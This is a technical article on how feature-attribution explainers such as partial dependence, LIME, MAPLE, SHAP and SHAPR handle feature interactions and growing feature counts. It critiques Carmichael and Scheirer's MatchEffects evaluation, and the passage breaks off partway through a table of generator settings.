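# How the accuracy of LIME, SHAP and related explainers changes with the number of features and with feature interactions

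## Feature attributions and feature interactions

A feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, or features, by assigning each one a number. For a model that estimates house prices, the features might be floor area, age and distance to a highway. Nobody can tell from the parameters of a neural network or a large collection of decision trees how it combines its features, so researchers have built explainers, methods that need only feed a finished model altered inputs and record the outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known explainers, with the example of a model that diagnoses influenza. For one patient, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight.

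Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods share one form. Each approximates the model around a given input by a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Here d is the number of features, zⱼ is 1 if feature j keeps its actual value and 0 if that value is replaced, φ₀ is a baseline, and φⱼ is the amount that feature j contributes to this one prediction. Some explanations aim only to find a small set of features that is enough to keep the output nearly unchanged. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, distinguish these from additive explanations, whose contributions should sum to roughly the model's output. An additive explanation can therefore have the right features in the right order and still have the wrong amounts.

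### Main effects and interaction effects

A sum with one term per feature describes some models better than others. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) write a model as a sum of terms, each of which depends on a subset of the features. A main effect is a term that depends on one feature. An interaction effect is a term that depends on two or more features and cannot be split into a sum of terms that each depend on fewer features.

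The condition about splitting affects which terms count as interactions. One of their sample expressions, for a model that receives four features, is x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. For positive values, log(x₁x₄) equals log x₁ + log x₄, so it is two main effects. The quotient x₄/x₁ can't be split this way, so it is an interaction.

Interaction order is the number of features in one interaction effect; the quotient has order two. The number of interactions is the count of such terms in the model. Dimensionality, d, is the number of features the model receives, including any it does not use. In the expression above, x₁ and x₄ are active features, while x₂ and x₃ are unused, or dummy, features. Adding more dummies would raise d without changing the interactions.

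A model with three features is enough to show what each explainer computes:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂x₃

Suppose the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and consider the input (0.5, 0.8, −0.5). The main effect, x₁, adds 0.5, and the second-order interaction, x₂x₃, adds 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The prediction is therefore 0.1, while the average prediction over all inputs is 0 because x₁ and x₂x₃ both average zero. An additive explainer must assign separate numbers to x₂ and x₃, although the formula gives only their joint contribution.

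### Partial dependence

The partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman published in 2001, is the oldest of the five explainers that Carmichael and Scheirer compare. To find the partial dependence on one feature, the analyst sets that feature to a chosen value in every row of a dataset, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) notes that the same procedure returns the model's average prediction when no feature is fixed. Subtracting that average centres the curve, so its height at each value is the difference from the average prediction.

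A PDP describes a whole model. To get an explanation of a single prediction from it, Carmichael and Scheirer compute each feature's curve at 100 points, join the points with straight lines and read off the height at the feature's actual value. In the example the three heights are:

- with x₁ = 0.5, the average of 0.5 + x₂x₃, which is 0.5;
- with x₂ = 0.8, the average of x₁ + 0.8x₃, which is 0;
- with x₃ = −0.5, the average of x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is 0.

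The average prediction is 0, so centring does not change the contributions, which are 0.5, 0 and 0. They sum to 0.5, while the prediction is 0.1, because they leave out the whole interaction.

The same result holds for other inputs, because the curve for x₂ is flat over its entire range. Raising x₂ raises the output where x₃ is positive and lowers it where x₃ is negative, and these effects cancel when averaged over the data. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns that a flat line can hide effects in this way. One remedy, from *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), is to draw a separate curve for each row before any averaging. For x₂ in the example, those curves would be straight lines with slopes between −1 and 1, one slope for each value of x₃.

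### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a model's behaviour near one input. It generates altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words removed or an image with some patches greyed out. It then runs the model on each copy and weights the copy by its closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, often after selecting a few features, and the coefficients are the explanation.

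With numerical data, LIME first converts each feature to a z-score by subtracting the feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each coefficient is then a slope per standard deviation and cannot be used directly as a contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation to recover the ordinary slope, then multiply by the feature's value to get the contribution.

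When the neighbourhood is so wide that it covers all the data about equally, the fit centres on the data mean. The slope for x₁ is 1. The slope for x₂ is the covariance of f with x₂ divided by the variance of x₂. That covariance is the average of x₂²x₃, which equals the average of x₂² times the average of x₃, which is zero. The slope for x₃ is zero for the same reason. Multiplying the slopes by the feature values gives contributions of about 0.5, 0 and 0. These values are approximate because averages over a finite random sample are never exactly zero.

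As the neighbourhood shrinks around the input, the fit approaches the tangent at that point. Its slopes are the partial derivatives of f, which are 1 for x₁, x₃ = −0.5 for x₂, and x₂ = 0.8 for x₃. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives contributions of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, and 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. Each of the two interacting features receives the full −0.4 from their interaction, so the tangent needs a constant of 0.4 to offset the double counting and match the prediction: 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1.

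Sampling between these extremes gives intermediate contributions. If the weighted sample is centred at (c₂, c₃) for the interacting features, and they remain independent within it, the best linear fit gives x₂ the slope c₃ and x₃ the slope c₂. A centre halfway between the data mean and the input, at (0.4, −0.25), gives contributions of 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.2 for x₂ and −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 for x₃. The user's choice of sampling scheme and kernel width can therefore move the contributions of x₂ and x₃ anywhere from 0 to −0.4, while x₁ stays at 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the fit matches the sampled outputs and showing the result to the user.

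### MAPLE

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) replaces LIME's distance-based neighbourhood with one learned from data. Its method, MAPLE, trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees grown with some randomness, on the outputs of the model being explained. Each tree sorts the data points into groups called leaves. If a point lands in the same leaf as the input being explained, the tree gives it a weight of one divided by the number of points in that leaf; otherwise, its weight is zero. The point's final weight is the average over all the trees, so two points count as close when the forest groups them together, whatever the distance between them.

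MAPLE also selects features. A procedure called DStump scores each feature by how much splits on it at the root of the trees reduce the spread of the outputs. MAPLE tries the best-scoring feature alone, then the best two, and so on, and keeps the number that predicts most accurately on held-out data. It then fits a weighted linear regression on the selected features. As with LIME, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value gives that feature's contribution.

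MAPLE's output for the example depends on the particular forest, but its selection step could miss x₂ and x₃. Splitting the data on x₂ alone, at any threshold, leaves an average output of zero on both sides, so the split reduces the spread of outputs only by chance. The same is true of x₃, so x₁ gets nearly all of the score. Plumb and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee that DStump finds the active features, but it assumes a model without interactions. The held-out test may still select x₂ and x₃, since deeper splits narrow the neighbourhood in both. Their contributions would then be near the tangent's −0.4 if the neighbourhood is tight. If the test leaves them out, both contributions are 0.

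### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered players who earn a payoff together and asked how to divide it fairly. In the application to models the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A coalition is a subset S of the features held at their actual values while the rest vary. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output for each coalition. With three features there are eight:

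- v of the empty coalition is 0, and v({1}) = 0.5;
- v({2}) = 0 and v({3}) = 0, since a product with one free factor averages zero;
- v({1,2}) = 0.5 and v({1,3}) = 0.5, for the same reason;
- v({2,3}) = −0.4, and v({1,2,3}) = 0.1, the prediction itself.

The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average of what j adds to every coalition that lacks it:

φⱼ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

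The sum runs over all coalitions S without j, and s is the number of features in S. For three features the weights are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out in full. Hence:

φ₁ = 1/3 (0.5 − 0) + 1/6 (0.5 − 0) + 1/6 (0.5 − 0) + 1/3 (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5

φ₂ = 1/3 (0 − 0) + 1/6 (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/6 (−0.4 − 0) + 1/3 (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2

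φ₃ = 1/3 (0 − 0) + 1/6 (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/6 (−0.4 − 0) + 1/3 (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2

*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) also gives an equivalent version that is easier to picture. The features join the coalition one at a time, and what each adds is averaged over all possible orders. In three of the six orders here, x₂ joins after x₃ and adds −0.4. In the other three, it joins before x₃ and adds nothing, so its average is −0.2.

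Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four conditions at once. The contributions and the baseline must add up to the full payoff, players who add the same amount to every coalition must receive the same contribution, a player who never adds anything must receive zero, and a player's contribution in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its contributions in each. In the example, these conditions determine the contributions without any averaging. The last condition allows x₁ and x₂x₃ to be treated separately, and the equal-treatment condition then splits the −0.4 equally between x₂ and x₃.

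The difficulty is cost. There are 2ᵈ coalitions, 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit of exact calculation at about ten features. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, starts from a result of Lundberg and Lee: Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. One chooses φ₀, …, φ_d to minimise

Σ k(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φⱼ]²

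where the inner sum covers the features in S. The weight k(S) is (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], and C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which turns these two cases into strict constraints: φ₀ must equal v of the empty coalition, and all the terms together must equal the prediction.

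For d = 3 the other six coalitions all have weight 1/3. Using the constraint φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 0.1 to simplify the three two-feature terms, the quantity to minimise is one third of

2(φ₁ − 0.5)² + φ₂² + (φ₂ + 0.4)² + φ₃² + (φ₃ + 0.4)²

The minimum is at φ₁ = 0.5, with φ₂ and φ₃ again at −0.2, halfway between 0 and −0.4. These values satisfy the constraint, but they predict −0.2 for the coalition {2}, whose true value is 0, and their predictions for {3}, {1,2} and {1,3} are also off by 0.2. The calculation used the exact values of all eight coalitions, so more queries to the model could not reduce these errors.

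The weights determine how the regression resolves that misfit. Suppose only the full coalition and the three that lack one feature get any weight, as in a very narrow LIME kernel. Four coefficients then fit four values exactly. The features get 0.5, −0.4 and −0.4, and the constant is 0.4, which is the same solution as the tangent. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that, in general, LIME's exponential kernel and the Shapley kernel distribute non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

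In practice Kernel SHAP makes two approximations. First, it samples coalitions with probabilities that follow k(S), because most coalitions have little weight. With ten features, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. The regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains, and estimates of them otherwise. Second, Kernel SHAP estimates v(S) by filling in the absent features from rows of background data and averaging the outputs. For the coalition {2}, that average is the background mean of x₁ plus 0.8 times the background mean of x₃. If a small background sample had means of 0.03 and 0.05, the estimate would be 0.07 where the true value is 0.

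### SHAPR

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the known values of the features in S. Kernel SHAP departs from that definition when it draws values for the missing features without regard to the known ones. This is harmless only if the features are independent. Aas and colleagues kept the regression but drew the missing values conditional on the known ones. Carmichael and Scheirer call this variant SHAPR, after the software package shapr.

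The replacement values have to come from an estimated conditional distribution, and Aas and colleagues offer four ways to estimate it. The first assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The second, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes only that the features depend on each other as they would in a joint normal distribution. The third gives more weight to data rows whose values for the features in S are close to the input's. In their experiments, the third method worked well when S had few features but did worse than the first two when S had more. The fourth therefore uses the third method when S is small and one of the first two when S is larger.

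The features in the example are independent, so the conditional distribution is the same as the unconditional one and the exact answer remains 0.5, −0.2, −0.2. SHAPR must still estimate the dependence between features, and chance correlations in the data can affect the result.

### One prediction, several answers

With unlimited data, the calculations above come out as follows.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Constant | Total |
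|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred partial dependence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit around the data mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tangent at the input | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods compare a prediction with different baselines. In an example from Aas and colleagues, a model predicts a driver's probability of crashing. Shapley values explain the difference between this driver's prediction and the average for everyone with a licence, whereas LIME explains the difference from the average for similar drivers. But different baselines don't explain all of the disagreement, because partial dependence and Shapley values both start from the overall average and still give different results for x₂ and x₃.

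Every row gives x₁ its main effect of 0.5, the amount in the formula. The rows differ only in how they attribute the interaction. The formula contains a joint contribution of −0.4 for x₂ and x₃ but no separate value for either, so judging the accuracy of any of these explanations requires a rule for comparing separate contributions with a joint one.

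## What counts as an accurate explanation

Explainers disagree on real data too. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, trained a random forest on a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. LIME and SHAP ranked different features first for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, or 39%. The dataset can't settle which explainer was right, because it records which mushrooms are poisonous but not how the forest recognises them. Researchers have tried several ways of deciding such cases.

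### Human annotations and constructed data

Some tests compare an explanation with human judgement. For example, people mark the part of a photograph that shows the object, and an explainer scores well if it highlights the same part. A high score means that the explanation looks plausible to people, but the model may still rely on something else. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explainer will highlight the water and score poorly against annotations that mark the boat. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore treat annotations as a measure of plausibility and reserve the word "fidelity" for agreement with the model.

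Another approach is to build the data so that certain features must matter. Yalcin and Fan's team generated strings from a set of rules, each of which adds a fixed fragment. A string is positive if any one rule was used more than a set number of times, and the symbols added by that rule are the correct explanation. In one example, the threshold is two and the string is 11000000, made of the fragments 11, 00, 00 and 00. The rule for 00 was used three times, so the last six symbols make the string positive. An explainer's score is the share of those six symbols that appear among its six top-ranked features.

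This removes human opinion, but the rule describes the data, and the classifier may have learned a different one. Yalcin and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring only the strings that the classifier labels correctly, but a classifier can still use the wrong symbols to reach a correct label. They found that explanations were more accurate when the classifier was more accurate. We would expect this if weaker classifiers had learned less of the rule and the score counted their failures as explainer errors. The score also covers only which features an explainer picks, so it can't detect whether the explainer gives a feature the wrong amount of importance.

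### Yardsticks taken from the model

Removal tests don't require guessing what the model has learned. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library for comparing explainers that includes several of these tests. Its "faithfulness" test removes one feature at a time by averaging over the feature's possible values and records the absolute change in the model's output. The score is the correlation between those changes and the numbers the explainer assigns to the features.

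In the earlier example, f = x₁ + x₂x₃ at the input (0.5, 0.8, −0.5), removing x₁ changes the output by 0.5, and removing either x₂ or x₃ changes it by 0.4. Partial dependence, the linear fit around the mean, the tangent and the Shapley values all have a correlation of 1 with these changes, although the amounts they give x₂ range from 0 to −0.4. Correlation is 1 whenever two lists of numbers lie on a rising straight line, which happens here for any explanation that gives x₂ and x₃ equal amounts and x₁ a larger one.

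Retraining the model after each removal is a way to avoid feeding it unrealistic inputs. But the retrained model is no longer the one being explained, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results can be inaccurate when features are strongly correlated.

Gradients take little computation, and Riccardo Guidotti's test framework uses the gradient with respect to each feature as the correct explanation for some models of tabular data. *On the Objective Evaluation of Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) objects that this is a proxy. A gradient gives the effect of a small change in a feature, which can be very different from what the feature contributes. If a model adds 10 points to a risk score for anyone over 65, the gradient with respect to age is zero for a 70-year-old, although age contributes 10 points. Testing against gradients also favours explainers that approximate the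 tangent, such as LIME with a narrow neighbourhood.

For explainers meant to estimate Shapley values, Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the estimates with the exact values. They use synthetic data with a known distribution, so they can compute the expected output for every coalition. Their score is again a correlation, so all four explanations in the example would also get 1 here, though only one consists of Shapley values.

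Exact Shapley values also depend on how the value function fills in absent features. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which is a copy of x₁. If the value function draws absent features independently of the known ones, x₁ receives all the credit. If it draws them conditional on the known ones, x₂ reveals the value of x₁, so each receives half. Liu and colleagues prefer the unconditional version for explaining what a model did, such as refusing a loan, and the conditional version for learning about the data.

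Exact Shapley values are a good standard for measuring how well an explainer estimates them, but not for deciding whether they are the right thing to estimate. By that standard, the tangent is wrong even though it describes the model's slope perfectly, and exact Shapley values are right by definition, even when they reveal little about an interaction.

The remaining way to judge accuracy is to explain a model whose terms the tester already knows. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares explanations with the terms of logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers. The log-odds of both are sums with one term per feature, so they have no interactions on that scale. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier tests that took the coefficients of a linear model as the true contributions. In the model 3x, the coefficient is 3, but at x = 0.1 the contribution is 0.3.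 Their own test includes models with interaction effects and compares explanations with the amount that each term adds to the prediction. It measures exact amounts, but only for models that split into a sum of several terms.

### Estimation error and representation error

An explanation can be inaccurate because the explainer computed it badly or because one number per feature is not enough to describe the model's behavior.

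Estimation error is the gap between an explainer's output and the output it would give with unlimited queries to the model and the full background data. Small background samples cause it in SHAP, and random sampling of neighbours causes it in LIME. More computation or more data reduces it.

More computation does not remove representation error, which is why even the exact Shapley values did not match some coalitions in the example. An explanation that assigns 0.5 to x₁ and a joint −0.4 to x₂ and x₃, applied only when both are present, would match all eight coalitions.

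*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) looked for this kind of loss with iBreakDown, an explainer that can report a joint contribution for features that interact. iBreakDown reported more interactions when the researchers allowed more complex interactions in a model, and they concluded that purely additive explanations would oversimplify such models. But iBreakDown also reported interactions in models that had none, so the counts overstate the loss by an unknown amount.

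An accuracy test can detect one kind of error and miss another. Comparing SHAP's output with exact Shapley values measures only estimation error. It is less clear which kind of error a comparison with the model's own terms measures, because the result depends on how the tester matches an interaction term to the contributions of individual features.

### Matching by shared features

Lundberg and Lee require only that an additive explanation's contributions together approximate the prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer apply the same idea to parts of the model. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, works as follows:

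- List the features in each model term and in each explainer term.
- Link a model term to an explainer term whenever they share a feature.
- Collect all terms that are connected, directly or through a chain of links, into one effect group.
- Add up the model's contributions in each group, add up the explainer's, and compare the two sums.

If both sides of a group list exactly the same sets of features, the algorithm compares those sets one by one instead. This exception matters for explainers that report interactions.

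In the example, the model's terms use {1} and {2,3}, and the explainers' terms use {1}, {2} and {3}. The term x₁ links only to the contribution of x₁. The product x₂x₃ links to the contributions of both x₂ and x₃. There are two groups, with these sums:

| | Group {1} | Group {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Centred partial dependence | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tangent at the input | 0.5 | −0.8 |
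| Linear fit centred halfway to the input | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Partial dependence leaves out the interaction and the tangent counts it twice, while the Shapley values match exactly. The linear fit whose sample is centered halfway between the data mean and the input also matches exactly, but this is less reassuring because the comparison ignores the fit's constant of 0.1. With that constant, the fit predicts 0.2 where the model outputs 0.1, yet the explanation still gets a perfect score.

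Chains of links can produce large groups. If the model also had a term x₃x₄, feature 3 would connect the two products, and MatchEffects would compare one total for x₂, x₃ and x₄ with the total of both products. An explainer that overstated one product by 0.3 and understated the other by 0.3 would pass. Adding interactions to a model therefore tends to leave fewer and coarser comparisons.

Dummy features form their own groups, whose true sum is zero. Carmichael and Scheirer treat tiny explained contributions as zero, which they note tends to help the explainers when a model has dummy features.

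### An overlap score for the matching

If an explainer reported one contribution for all the features together, the algorithm would put every model term in the same group. The sums would agree, but the explanation would be useless. To flag such cases, Carmichael and Scheirer calculate an overlap score, MaIoU (mean-average intersection-over-union). For each link, they divide the number of features that the two terms share by the number that appear in either term. They average these ratios over the links in each group and then average the results over the groups.

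In the example, the link in group {1} scores 1. In the other group, {2,3} shares one of its two features with {2} and the other with {3}, so both links score 1/2. The MaIoU is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. With a single contribution for all three features, the links would score 1/3 and 2/3, and the MaIoU would be 0.5.

An explainer also scores low when it omits features that the model uses. For models trained on Boston house prices, MAPLE's feature selection lowered its MaIoU to 0.214, while the other four explainers scored 0.979.

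The score is much less informative about chains. When an explainer gives one number per feature, the overlap on any link is 1 divided by the number of features in the model term. A model made only of pairwise products therefore has a MaIoU of 0.5, whether or not the pairs share features. For example, the chain x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₉x₁₀ puts ten features into one group, so the test compares only the grand total. Five separate pairs allow five comparisons but get the same score. Carmichael and Scheirer's results for images of handwritten digits fit this pattern. Each interaction in their network involved two pixels, and all five explainers had a MaIoU of exactly 0.5. To interpret the distances, readers would also need the number of groups and their sizes.

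### Different formulas for the same model

The model's own terms are a firm standard only if there is one way to write them. For positive inputs, log(x₁x₄) can be written as one term or as two main effects, log x₁ + log x₄. If the tester's software leaves the logarithm whole, x₁ and x₄ form one group and the test compares only the sum of their contributions. If the software splits it, the test compares each feature's contribution separately, and an explainer that gives too much to x₁ and too little to x₄ will fail even if the errors cancel in the sum. Carmichael and Scheirer find the additive structure with a symbolic algebra program, which can split the logarithm safely only if both inputs are specified as positive. In their sample expression, x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, the choice makes no difference, because the quotient puts the two features in one group either way.

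Grouping does protect against another ambiguity. If x₂ and x₃ have means μ₂ and μ₃, then

x₂x₃ = (x₂ − μ₂)(x₃ − μ₃) + μ₃x₂ + μ₂x₃ − μ₂μ₃

The left side is a pure product, and the right side has two main effects, a different interaction and a constant. Comparing terms one at a time would give different answers for the two versions. MatchEffects puts x₂ and x₃ in the same group in both versions, so the total is the same as long as the constant stays with them.

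However, moving a constant from one group of features to another changes the groups' contributions without changing the model. For example, x₁ + x₂x₃ equals (x₁ + 1) + (x₂x₃ − 1), but the true contributions at the example input are 0.5 and −0.4 in the first form and 1.5 and −1.4 in the second. Once the features are divided into separate groups, the sum of each group's terms is determined except for such a constant. Whoever designs a test has to choose where to put the constants, and that choice can favour some explainers over others.

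### Putting the explainers on one scale

Converting LIME's coefficients from z-scores to the original units also changes the intercept. If θⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are that feature's mean and standard deviation, then

θ₀ + Σ θⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ = [θ₀ − Σ θⱼμⱼ/σⱼ] + Σ (θⱼ/σⱼ)xⱼ

The contribution of feature j is (θⱼ/σⱼ)xⱼ. The term in square brackets is the new intercept, which is not assigned to any feature or group. The test also leaves out MAPLE's intercept.

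SHAP needs a different correction, because its contributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction, while the model's terms sum to f(x). Carmichael and Scheirer add the missing averages back group by group:

corrected sum = Σ φⱼ + Σ E[Cᵢ]

The first sum is over the features in the group, the second is over the model terms Cᵢ in the group, and E[Cᵢ] is the average of Cᵢ over the background data. The same applies to SHAPR.

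Both corrections are algebraically sound, but they do not treat SHAP and LIME equally. For example, the term cosh(x), with x uniform between −1 and 1, has an average of 1.175 and contributes 1.128 at x = 0.5. SHAP's contribution is 1.128 − 1.175 = −0.047, and adding the average back gives exactly 1.128. A wide LIME fit has a slope of zero, because the curve is symmetric, and an intercept of 1.175. The test discards the intercept and records a contribution of zero, which is an error of 1.128. Including the intercept would reduce the error to 0.047.

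A practical reason for dropping the intercept is that, in a model with many terms, it combines all their constants, and LIME can't divide it among the features. But SHAP can't divide its average prediction among the model's terms either. The tester does that, using knowledge of the model that no user of SHAP would have. The difference matters most for terms with averages far from zero. Squares, square roots, exponentials and logarithms all have non-zero averages on the test inputs, and when Carmichael and Scheirer's model generator draws a non-linear function of one input, it draws one of these four more than half the time.

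A fairer comparison would subtract the averages from the model's terms, from the partial dependence curves and, by using (θⱼ/σⱼ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), from the contributions of LIME and MAPLE. SHAP would need no correction, and the position of a constant in the formula would no longer matter. In the cosh example, the true value would be −0.047 and LIME would give 0. Subtracting the averages would not correct every LIME explanation. In x₁ + x₂x₃ they are already zero, and the tangent would still count the interaction twice.

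Partial dependence may be at a larger disadvantage. Carmichael and Scheirer's appendix defines a feature's contribution as the interpolated height of its curve and does not describe centring the curve. An uncentred curve includes the average of everything else in the model. If the model is cosh(x₁) + … + cosh(x₁₀), each curve is 9 × 1.175 ≈ 10.6 above the feature's true contribution. A dummy feature, which the model ignores, would be assigned the whole average prediction, about 11.8, instead of zero. If the code follows the description, part of partial dependence's measured error comes from this offset, which can grow with the number of features even without interactions.

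### Distance measures and their traps

After matching, each explanation is a list of group sums b₁, …, b_K to set against the true sums a₁, …, a_K. Carmichael and Scheirer measure the difference in two ways. Euclidean distance is

√[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_K − b_K)²]

and cosine distance is

1 − (a₁b₁ + … + a_Kb_K) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the aₖ. Euclidean distance measures the size of the disagreement in the units of the model's output. Cosine distance measures the angle between the two lists. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

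Euclidean and cosine distance can rank explanations differently. In the example, partial dependence and the tangent both have a Euclidean distance of 0.4, because one gives the interacting pair 0.4 too much and the other 0.4 too little. Partial dependence has a cosine distance of 0.22 and the tangent has one of 0.06, so the tangent looks much better by that measure.

Euclidean distance rises with the number of groups even if the explanation of each group gets no worse. If each of the K groups is off by e, the distance is e√K, so an error of 0.1 per group gives a distance of 0.1 for one group and 1 for a hundred. Since models with more features tend to have more groups, a plot of Euclidean distance against the number of features will slope upwards for this reason alone. Dividing the distance by √K would remove the effect. The distance also depends on the scale of the output, so a few models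 with very large outputs can dominate the average.

Cosine distance misses some errors. Because it ignores scale, an explanation that doubles every contribution has a distance of 0. One large group can also hide errors in the others. If the true sums are 10, 0.1 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 10, −0.1 and −0.1, two of the three signs are wrong, but the distance is only 0.0004. The distance is undefined if an explanation assigns zero to everything.

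With a single group, the cosine distance for each input is either 0 or 2, depending on whether the two sums have the same sign. Carmichael and Scheirer plot SHAP's results for the expression with the logarithm and the quotient, where x₁ and x₄ form one group, and report an average cosine distance of 0.492. This means that SHAP's sum had the wrong sign for about a quarter of the inputs. Only the average Euclidean distance, which was 2.54, shows how far off the sums were.

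For individual effects, Carmichael and Scheirer use a third measure, the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE). They square the differences between an effect's true and explained contributions over n inputs, average them and take the square root. They then divide by the interquartile range of the true contributions, which is the spread of their middle half, so that effects with different units can be compared. The NRMSE works poorly for effects that rarely vary. If an effect's true contribution is zero for 90% of the inputs, both quartiles are zero and the NRMSE is undefined. If the middle half varies only slightly, even a small error gives a large NRMSE.

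### What the group sums hide

The Shapley values matched both groups in the example, and this was no accident of the numbers. Write the model as a sum over its effect groups:

f(x) = F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_K(x)

Each Fₖ contains all the model terms in group k and depends only on that group's features. The value function v(S) is an average of model outputs, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

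v(S) = v₁(S) + v₂(S) + … + v_K(S)

where vₖ(S) is the corresponding average of Fₖ alone. Shapley's conditions then do the rest. The Shapley values for v are the sums of those for v₁ to v_K. Features outside group k never change vₖ, so they receive nothing from it. The features inside the group must share the full amount that vₖ gains between the empty coalition and the complete one. Therefore

Σ φⱼ over group k = Fₖ(x) − average of Fₖ

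Adding the average back to correct for mean-centring gives Fₖ(x), the true sum. The argument holds for interactions of any order, from a product of two features to a product of thirty, and for any combination of overlapping interactions. It also holds when features are correlated, provided the value function draws replacements without regard to the known features. For SHAPR, which does take them into account, features in different groups must also be independent.

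Exact Shapley values computed on the full background data thus get a perfect score on this test for every model, including models whose interactions they represent badly. For SHAP, the test can detect only estimation error. For partial dependence, LIME and MAPLE, it also detects errors in the group sums that can remain even with unlimited data.

SHAP's estimation error can come from two sources. With a limited number of sampled coalitions, the regression may assign some of one group's contribution to another. Kernel SHAP forces its contributions to add up to the right total, so a shortfall elsewhere must balance any excess in one group. The other possible source is the background data. Carmichael and Scheirer compute the averages they add back from the same data that SHAP receives, but SHAP condenses those data to 100 representative points. If the averages come from the uncondensed rows,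 they will not quite cancel the averages that SHAP subtracts.

In a model with only one group, sampling coalitions can't shift attribution to another group, so the only error left is the mismatch in averages, which would be the same for every input. Yet for the expression with the quotient, Carmichael and Scheirer describe a gap between SHAP and the truth that widens sharply as one of the features approaches zero. Neither source of error would explain this widening, and Carmichael and Scheirer don't identify a cause.

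The test checks only the sum of the contributions within a group, not how the explainer divides that sum among the features. For x₂ and x₃ in the example, it would accept −0.2 and −0.2, 0 and −0.4, or 100 and −100.4. A user who wants to know how much x₂ mattered would draw very different conclusions from these three explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their method can expose a poor explainer but can't prove that one is faithful for all models. If SHAP's error on this test rises with interaction order, the cause must be in how its values are computed, because the test doesn't measure what is lost by giving each interacting feature its own number.

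## A test of five explainers on 2,000 synthetic models

Carmichael and Scheirer used MatchEffects to compare five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas with up to 1,024 features. Explanations from all five (partial dependence, LIME, MAPLE, SHAP and SHAPR) were further from the true contributions when models had more features, more interactions, or more features per interaction. They reported the same numbers in a 2021 preprint and a 2023 workshop paper, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

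### How the formulas were built

The generator first sets aside the dummy features. Every remaining feature gets a main effect, which is either the plain feature or the feature inside one or more non-linear functions. The generator then picks random pairs or triples of active features and joins the members of each into an interaction. Five settings control the process:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
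| Number of features, d | 2, 4, 7, 16, 32, 64, 127, 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Dummy features, as a share of d | 0, 23.75%, 47.5%, 71.25%, 95% |
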